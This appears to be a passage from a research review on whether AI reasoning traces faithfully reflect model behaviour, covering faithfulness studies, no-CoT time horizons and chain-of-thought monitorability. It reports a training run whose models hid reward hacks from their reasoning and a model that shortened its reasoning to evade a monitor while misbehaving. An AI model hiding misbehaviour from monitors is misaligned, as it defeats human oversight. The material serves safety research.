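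| Model | Replies that disclosed an extreme thought | Replies that disclosed a plausible thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Models usually gave some other respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects did the same when explaining their choice of stockings.

Some of these rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every run with an inserted thought. That would include runs in which Einstein was on the list, so the model had no omission to explain. Without those runs, DeepSeek-R1's rate for extreme thoughts would rise only to about 7%, but its rate for plausible thoughts could be as high as 63%. The judge also required the reply to state the inserted reason and present it as the model's own, and a model might have some grounds for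 disowning a sentence that an experimenter wrote.

Models disclosed plausible inserted thoughts much more often than extreme ones, which suggests that acceptability affects what they disclose. Qwen3-235B could evidently report inserted thoughts, since it did so in 71% of cases when the thought was plausible. Its failure to report the extreme thoughts is therefore weak evidence that it had no access to them.

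In this experiment, the original trace was a better source than the later explanation because it contained the cause in plain words, which the explanation left out. This supports Ericsson and Simon's preference for relying on what people say while working rather than on the reasons they give when asked, although the experimenters had put the words stating the cause in the trace themselves.

### A training run that penalised written reasoning

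Training can change how much a trace reveals even when the behaviour persists. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an accidental example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for example with code that works only on the tests.

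Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2% of the hacks at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

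The 61% figure makes the loss of information look larger than it was. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most hacks still left some sign in the text, but anyone tracking the model by counting suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that hacking was becoming rarer.

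The model in this run mentioned nearly nine in ten hacks before the penalty took effect. Anthropic's study also included reinforcement learning that taught models to exploit hints for reward. According to Young, those models mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time, even though their training apparently included no such penalty. METR's argument may explain the difference, since taking an answer from a hint requires no planning, whereas writing a program that gets around its tests usually does.

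Jia and colleagues changed training to make traces more informative. During model updates, they weakened the prompt's direct influence on the answer, for instance by preventing the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, so learning had to rely more on the written reasoning. The shortcuts used by models trained this way were more explicit in their traces.

### How an unexplained concept differs from an unmentioned cue

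Google's result shows that a model can write less about something while doing it more. This is a reason not to conclude from the rarity of concept explanations in RACE-Bench that the models lacked the concepts. But nobody has reported a penalty for explaining idempotency, and an agent may leave out the explanation just because the idea is obvious.

A reader would not suspect that a cue influenced the answer unless the trace mentioned it. If a trace argues for B on medical grounds but the model chose B because of the professor, the reader forms a false belief about how the model got its answer. A log that leaves out the definition of idempotency rarely misleads anyone this way, because it offers no rival explanation.

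A definition by Jia and colleagues makes the difference more precise. They call a chain of thought *C* complete if, once you have read it, the prompt *P* tells you almost nothing more about the answer *A*:

```
I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
```

The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information, the amount that *P* adds to what *C* already reveals about *A*. Suppose that a trace reasons its way to option C and the model then answers B, as the hint suggested. The prompt now predicts the answer better than the trace does, so the trace is incomplete. (A trace that argued fluently for B without mentioning the hint could pass, which is a weakness of the definition.)

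A concept that the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, not in the prompt. A trace that reads "create the key before the loop" may therefore include everything in the prompt that is relevant to the code, and count as complete, without explaining anything. Planted-cue tests measure whether a trace mentions what the model took from its input, but not whether it mentions what the model already knew.

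The cues are also mostly misleading or improper, and models may treat them differently from useful information. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A familiar concept that helps an agent write correct code is more like a helpful hint. The similarity to the 2% in RACE-Bench is a coincidence, but both results fit the idea that models comment on what is odd or troublesome and use other information without mentioning it.

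METR's finding leads to a similar expectation, since an agent can put the key outside the loop without writing out any steps. But it would probably need written steps to work out from a payment service's undocumented behaviour when a key expires, and those steps should appear in the trace.

Planted cues are a bigger problem for the other half of the RACE-Bench argument, which infers understanding from success. If an influence can decide an answer without appearing in the trace, a shortcut can too. Even when a log contains an explanation, the model may have used a shortcut. In one of Jia and colleagues' tasks, a model has to repair faulty code and is rewarded for passing visible tests. They set out to prevent the model from writing a program that just looks up the expected outputs while its chain of thought describes a genuine analysis of the bug.

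## Traces that do not match the competence behind the answer

A trace can misrepresent what a model understands even when nobody has planted a cue or penalised its reasoning. The clearest case is a correct answer after incorrect working. When a person does this, usually their mistakes cancelled out or they guessed. A language model may also have worked out the answer internally while writing something else.

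### Correct answers after invalid steps

Programs can't reliably check reasoning in ordinary language, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. iGSM generates artificial school mathematics problems and records how every quantity depends on the others. One problem describes the manatees in a salt marsh and the organs in a manatee, then asks how many organs the marsh has. The arithmetic starts again from zero at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

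The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, with correct solutions that contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on problems of up to 23 operations. A program counted a trace as valid if it met four conditions:

1. Each step uses only names that the trace has already defined.
2. Each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
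3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends with the quantity in the question.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

In one problem, mitral valves are the only organs a cheetah can have. To find the number of cells in a cheetah, the model should have multiplied the number of mitral valves in the cheetah by the number of cells in each valve. It instead used the number of cells in each pericardium, a different organ. But the cheetah has zero mitral valves, so the product was zero either way, and both the arithmetic and the final answer were correct.

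The 31.6% includes some much less serious faults. Of the 750 invalid traces, 366 failed on form, in one case because the model wrote a capital U after defining only a small u. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. In 143 traces, or 6% of the correct answers, a wrong value entered the calculation but the final answer was still correct, usually because a later step multiplied the value by zero. Zeros are common in iGSM (a program that always answered zero would score about 15%), so such cases may be rarer elsewhere.

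Puduppully and colleagues accept that a model with an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. They also trained a model on traces copied from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of the problems within the training range, most of which were short. A model trained to write no trace did slightly better, so the copied traces did not help. But a model trained on traces with the first 30% of their sentences scrambled solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. The readable remainder of each trace must have helped.

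Well-chosen steps can also mislead readers about how well a model plans. Earlier researchers had taken the short solutions of iGSM models as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues kept each problem's text but asked about a different quantity, and the share of correct 20-operation solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the original quantity, which suggests that the models had partly learned to calculate towards the end of the chain. Still, 96% of the correct solutions to the new questions had no unnecessary steps, so this habit can't easily account for all of the apparent planning.

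Much larger models also reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a genuine error. This count is approximate because physicists and a pair of debating models, who labelled the solutions separately, agreed on whether there was an error 79% of the time, and the lead author decided 16 of the 24 cases.

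Yeadon and colleagues then asked eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find the errors. Giving these monitors the correct answer raised their detection rate by 30 percentage points when a solution's answer was wrong, but did not detectably improve it when the answer was right and the reasoning was flawed. In another test, seven of the monitors were given a solution's own wrong answer, labelled as known to be correct. Their detection rate was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. The monitors had relied heavily on whether a solution's answer matched the one they were given. An evaluator who trusts an agent's reasoning because its code passed the tests could make the same mistake.

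### Text written after the answer is settled

A trace can also be sound at every step and still come too late to have produced the answer. To find out when a model settles on an answer, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once. In the following sequence, A0 is the answer before any reasoning and A1 is the answer after one sentence:

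```
A0   A1   A2   A3   A4   A5   A6
C    C    B    C    D    D    D
```

The answer last changes with the fourth sentence, so the fifth and sixth made no difference. The brief switch to B probably means little. Datta and colleagues smoothed out such flips by counting only answers that lasted for several sentences.

On average, Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries, and it wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The type of task made a large difference:

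| Task | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Answer never changed, GPT-OSS-20B (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 96.1% |

Both models usually had to write something to get the mathematics right, or at least to reach their final answer. But they would almost always have chosen the same tool without any reasoning. A careful comparison of tools in an agent's log may therefore have had no effect on the agent's choice.

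However, a model may be unsure of its answer at first even if that answer never changes. A forced answer shows which option the model favors, but not how strongly. The model might guess C at the start and become confident only after checking the alternatives. Datta and colleagues tested models of up to about 30 billion parameters and warn that larger ones may behave differently.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to detect when a model had internally committed to an answer. This method converts the activity at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They counted a model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the text had stated the answer by that step. Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of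 steps. Agreement ranged from 92% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on a test of academic knowledge to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task.

Of the detected mismatches, 58% were "confabulated steps", in which the text continued but the probability of the answer hardly changed. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that showed only this pattern, accuracy stayed the same, but replacing other steps lowered it. This is good evidence that much of the text did not contribute to the answer.

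Confabulated steps are weaker evidence that the models had decided early. A step can also count as confabulated when the correct answer's probability stays low after the text has mentioned that answer. 85% of the confabulated steps occurred without the pattern that Li and colleagues call premature convergence, in which the model commits to the answer at least two steps before writing it. Their measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one looks undecided.

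In much larger models, early commitment to an answer depends on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of identifying the final answer early: answers the model was forced to give partway through its reasoning, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity, and a monitor that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the first two methods identified the final answer long before the monitor did. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together as the text grew. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the classifier's rate of improvement and the monitor's averaged 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227.

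This agrees with METR's view that written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it. A model that already has the right answer at A0 didn't need its long derivation, so it is more capable than the derivation suggests. Similarly, an agent that spends a page deciding where to create the idempotency key may have been going to put it outside the retry loop all along. In that case the page is a poor record of the decision, but if the argument is correct, it still shows that the agent can explain the choice.

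### Important-looking steps

Even when a trace does affect the answer, readers may not be able to tell which parts of it matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures a step's importance by having the model continue its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it:

```
importance = share of continuations from after the step that reach the original answer
           − share of continuations from before the step that reach it
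```

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote, in very similar words, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That step uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. When language models were asked to pick out these steps from the text, the best judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the attainable score on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on solutions with right answers. The difference may be partly an artefact, because the consequential step in a wrong solution is often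 the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

A step can be necessary and still score zero. If an agent would write "every retry has to carry the same key" in nearly all of its continuations, the sentence scores close to zero even if the code depends on it. The measure finds the points where the outcome was still open. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be reasonable, because the judges could have chosen steps that the argument needs but the model would have written anyway. The study also had no human readers, who might do better or worse than the judges.

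### Correct definitions without correct use

A trace that explains a concept correctly seems to be better evidence, since the explanation is something the model can evidently produce. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example or definition as valid or invalid, with *f\** as the correct interpretation. A keystone *S* is a small set of questions that people can answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if it passes the keystone but has the wrong interpretation:

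```
f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S,   but   f ≠ f*
```

Seven models defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, and got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then tested each model in three other ways on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Test | Example of the task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
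| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku with a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The potemkin rate for classification is twice the error rate, so a rate of 1 corresponds to guessing. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

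*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the study for having no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so passing a definition test may not show understanding even in people. Ryle's chess player, who recites maxims and plays badly, is a similar human counterexample. The author also halves all three rates, objecting that the doubling inflates them, although Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only for tasks where guessing would be right half the time. The author still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise poorly.

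If people can also define a concept without being able to apply it, that undermines the claim that no human could combine these answers. But it also means that an explanation, whether in a trace or from a person, is weak evidence of the ability to apply the concept. The cause of the failures in these tests is still unclear. Writing a poem to a set pattern takes more than knowing the pattern, so some errors may be failures of execution, like those of the ICLWorld agents that identified a rule and then broke it. Some of the labels treated as correct are also debatable, since the psychology examples came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

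Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 did not apply concepts much better overall than DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 made fewer classification errors but considerably more editing errors. Consistency is therefore not enough to show that a model understands a concept correctly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

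A newer test of software terms found an error in the opposite direction. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that models often accepted definitions that the researchers had altered to make them false. In demand paging, for example, an operating system loads parts of a program into memory only when something refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a definition that omitted this condition, but supplied the condition itself in its reasoning. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. The researchers suggest that broad knowledge lets a model fill a gap without noticing it. If so, Claude understood demand paging despite its wrong verdict, and its trace showed that understanding better than its answer did.

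### Traces as stored working state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, argue that many of these mismatches look strange only because people read the trace as an explanation. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds, in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. The person would write whatever they needed in order to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out most of the thinking behind each word.

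A model is in the same position, because only the text carries new information from one forward pass to the next. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program needs the first five numbers to calculate the sixth, but the list does not include the rule that connects them. A second program could add ten to every number it stored and subtract ten whenever it read one. It would work just as well, but anyone who read its stored list as the Catalan numbers would have the wrong values.

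This view helps explain why code agents rarely define the concepts they use. An agent needs to write down new information, such as the name of the payment function or the result of the last test, but not what the model learned about idempotency in training. These notes can still be evidence of understanding. If they keep recording the right facts about lost replies, and the agent's code follows from those facts, the most likely reason is that the agent understands the problem, even though no sentence explains it.

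The second program is a weaker guide to current models, because the possibility of a private code does not show that they use one. Levy and colleagues suggest that the phrase "I need to reconsider this approach" might encode something other than reconsidering. But Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted considerably. Their results were mixed on whether these expressions and the shifts happened at the same moment, but the expressions seem to accompany real uncertainty more often than not. The models trained on scrambled traces learned to use text that nobody could read, but only after researchers trained them to write it.

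### Imperfect explanations that predict behaviour

An explanation can omit most of the computation and still tell a reader what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain its decision. Five other models then predict its answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

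```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the explaining model. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when models predicted their own behaviour in advance, so a model may reveal more about itself when it explains a particular decision.

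Mayne et al. and Levy et al. define a faithful explanation differently. A stated rule can predict a model's answers well without describing the computation behind them. Prediction is often the more useful standard for judging understanding, because it checks whether a model's explanation matches its behavior in new cases, where potemkin understanding fails. The test covers only choices between two options, mostly about short profiles of patients, employees or customers, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to agents writing code.

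Some explanations made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. Its answer gave readers no reason to doubt this principle, but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

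## How much models can do with no written reasoning

The less a model needs to write to do a task, the less a reader can conclude from what its trace leaves out. Researchers have measured how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and that ability grew quickly in 2026.

### Combining two facts silently

A two-hop question requires a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. To answer "In which city was the composer of *Carmen* born?", the model has to get from *Carmen* to Bizet, and from Bizet to Paris. With a chain of thought, it can write "Bizet" and then look up where he was born. If it must answer at once, it has to do both lookups within one forward pass.

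A model could correctly answer that the composer of *Carmen* was born in Paris without using Bizet, because *Carmen* was first performed in Paris and the two names often appear together. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled out such shortcuts by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Suppose the training texts say that Bizet is the favourite composer of a fictional Dana Orvell. No text connects Orvell with Paris, so a model that can name her favourite composer's birthplace without writing out any reasoning has probably combined the invented fact with what it already knew about Bizet.

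Models could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real, as in this example, but failed when both were invented (Orvell's piano teacher is Ivo Marsh, and Marsh was born in Turin). Balesni and colleagues treat the successes as definitive evidence of silent two-hop reasoning, but warn that the failures may come from an artificial set-up that differs from how large models normally learn. For example, fine-tuning might store both invented facts in the same layers, so that the first lookup finishes too late for the second to begin. Atkinson found a similar dependence on where training stores information in experiments with learned preferences. An experimenter who tested only pairs of invented facts would have wrongly concluded that models must write to combine facts.

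Longer chains of reasoning are harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". A model learned to answer two-hop questions from about 20,000 examples. It needed ten times as many for three hops and a hundred times as many for four. With fifty times as many, it got only 6% of the four-hop questions right.

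The cause was the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, the original 20,000 examples were enough. They also found the intermediate names in successive layers of the network, and the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops. These models were tiny, so the exact figures don't apply to current ones. But the result suggests that a model is more likely to combine ideas without written reasoning if its training data often combined them, as programming texts often do with retried payments and idempotency.

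### Silent ability measured in human time

Most coding work does not divide neatly into hops, so researchers also measure silent ability by how long the same task takes a person. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the human completion time at which it succeeds half the time when it has to answer without reasoning in text. To estimate it, researchers fit a logistic curve to the results, which has this form:

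```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

t = time the task takes a person
h = the model's time horizon
s = how steeply success falls as tasks get longer
```

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related skills. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, though the 95% interval runs from under a minute to about an hour. This horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, horizons with written reasoning have grown about twice as fast as those without it, so writing has added more and more to what models can do.

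Redwood Research suggests that AI companies track the no-CoT horizon, because it indicates the minimum amount of reasoning that a model could hide from a monitor. The horizon also helps in judging whether a model could have done a step silently when its trace doesn't explain it. A programmer who knows about idempotency needs only seconds to see that every retry must reuse the same key. DeepSeek V3.2, the model behind the main RACE-Bench results, is older than GPT-5.5 and may have a shorter horizon, but it could well manage a step of this size without written reasoning. But the horizon is an average over very different tasks, so it can't establish that a model silently applied a particular concept.

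### Training that makes traces less informative

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how a model's development affects what others can learn from its reasoning. It uses two indirect measures, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters because the model can leave that reasoning out of its trace. CoT controllability is a model's ability to shape its reasoning text on demand. To measure it, OpenAI gives a model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, then calculates the share of traces that comply.

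OpenAI found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before it is trained to follow instructions or reason at length) is associated with better reasoning without a written chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI calls its measures of no-CoT reasoning and controllability imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

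Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token i | all earlier tokens) )
```

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. Better prediction means lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining is designed to reduce. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI companies and publishes some of OpenAI's internal measurements.

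Better prediction plausibly improves silent reasoning because people rarely write down all their working. A programmer may think for several minutes and then type one line, and a model that predicts that line well has to reproduce some of the result of that thinking in a few forward passes. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning throughout, before anyone trains the model to write a chain of thought.

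On 5 December, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls, and called on all leading AI companies to publish the relationship for their own models. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, the post's central estimate is that an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes without writing out any reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continued, that task length would reach an hour in 2027.

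The analysis also covers 25 open-weight models. To compare them, it measured perplexity on one alignment team's internal code, documents and chat messages, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Some Claude models kept reasoning when told not to. The analysis excluded any model that did so in more than 10% of samples. For the other models, it marked any sample that contained reasoning as wrong. This marking would tend to understate those models' ability, since they may have been able to answer without the reasoning.

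These correlations are across models that differ in many ways. A newer model usually has lower perplexity, but it has also had more training of other kinds, which may have improved its ability to reason without writing. draganover recognises that perplexity is not the only cause and expects changes in architecture to raise no-CoT ability further. For someone reading a trace, how much the model can do without written reasoning matters more than why it can do it. An omission that would have been informative in a 2023 model's trace may be uninformative in the trace of a model from late 2026.

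### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document published with the model) that Astra's chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. OpenAI compared a monitor that read only the chain of thought with one that read only the model's actions and one that read both. When Astra knew that a monitor was present, it sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately while misbehaving, and the monitor that read only the reasoning missed some of that misbehaviour. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not do this. The monitors that read actions still worked well in most tests.

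OpenAI found a limit to this evasion when it asked Astra to solve a mathematical side task without alerting a monitor. A monitor that saw everything always caught it, so Astra apparently could not hide reasoning that it needed to write. The monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier. Still, the result is consistent with METR's finding that reasoning appears in the text when the model depends on it.

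The explanation for the decline is disputed. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. Such a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token, so it can do a longer calculation without writing. Marcus (2026) responded in *Red Alert* that the new techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote that the reported architecture might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, although the amount of hidden reasoning seemed limited. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki and his co-authors had asked developers in a 2025 position paper to evaluate and report precisely this.

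Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent a race toward models that can't be monitored, "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If hops increase in proportion to depth in large models, as Yao and colleagues found in smaller ones, twice the depth would allow chains of about twice as many hops, which is far from unlimited silent reasoning. Redwood Research has since proposed a way to calculate opaque serial depth, a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Companies could report this figure so that outsiders need not rely on leaks.

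In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, many of which developers have to supervise. Models are also better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

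OpenAI's researchers attribute Astra's decline mainly to this general increase in capability. The December analysis gives some reason to doubt that perplexity explains all of the decline. Barlark reports that Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. OpenAI's trend line included Astra, which pulled the line towards Astra's score. A gap this large is hard to attribute to noise, but it doesn't identify the cause. Possible causes include the looped architecture and changes in training data.

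### How far Astra gets without writing

*Think Fast* predicted that time horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The same team later tested Astra on 37 of that study's benchmarks. Astra ran at low reasoning effort, was told to give its final answer as the first token, and produced no hidden reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics questions alone, though some of those questions may have been in Astra's training data.

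The range is wide because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. A curve can't locate the point where a model fails half the time if the model hardly fails. The researchers therefore tried several ways of fitting it to the 31 benchmarks with short answers:

| Treatment of the benchmarks | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| Use the results as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, on which Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
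| Remove the benchmarks on which scores barely vary | 9 minutes |

The main estimate therefore depends on tests nobody ran. It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail a 96-hour task without writing, but less clear that it would never solve a two-hour one. The estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours depending on the number and length of the imaginary tasks. Even on the 19-minute estimate, Astra would be 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person about a minute and a half.

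The scores on individual benchmarks give a clearer picture:

| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Test-case prediction | 54% | 98% |
| Codeforces programming problems | 54% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-2 abstract puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of ten lookups without an error but did badly on Sudoku and KenKen, where one choice restricts many others and a solver usually has to try several possibilities. The Codeforces score should be interpreted differently from the others, because the model writes a whole program and each line can help with the next. Code agents can also build on what they have written, so they may do much more over a run than their no-CoT horizon suggests.

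Text can also help a model without expressing any reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77% to about 90%. The numbers were unrelated to the problems but gave the model extra positions at which to compute in parallel. They made little or no difference on several other benchmarks, and adding just ten numbers lowered one score by 14 percentage points.

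### A task that small models need to write about

Other evidence shows that written reasoning can still matter a lot, at least in small models. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a simulated file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone, and finish with the report locked. At the start, it could see which files were locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job locked or unlocked one file and announced which file it had changed, but not whether that file was now locked.

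If beta.log starts unlocked and the job flips it twice, it ends up unlocked. The agent can always work out the file's state, because the full history of announcements and commands stays in its prompt. When nobody issues a lock or unlock command in between, working out the state is the odd-or-even problem, which is much easier with written steps.

The researchers ran two open-weight models with reasoning switched on and off, and counted how often an attempt to move or delete a file was aimed at a locked one:

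| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 3.4–4.8% |

In these short episodes, the agents also completed the whole task more often when they reasoned. The ranges come from different settings for how much earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt, which made little difference. But in episodes of 16 turns, Qwen3-8B's completion rate fell from 28.5% without reasoning to 4.6% when it reasoned afresh at each step, and to 1.7% when it also kept all its earlier reasoning.

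Old notes could lead the agent into errors. Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 situations in which an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced that its lock had flipped. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of them, compared with 10 when the notes were absent. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it still moved the file in 21. In all 21, the file's lock had flipped before, and the agent's reasoning concluded that the file was unlocked. When the researchers numbered the announcements so that the agent could tell a new one from an old one, such errors fell by half.

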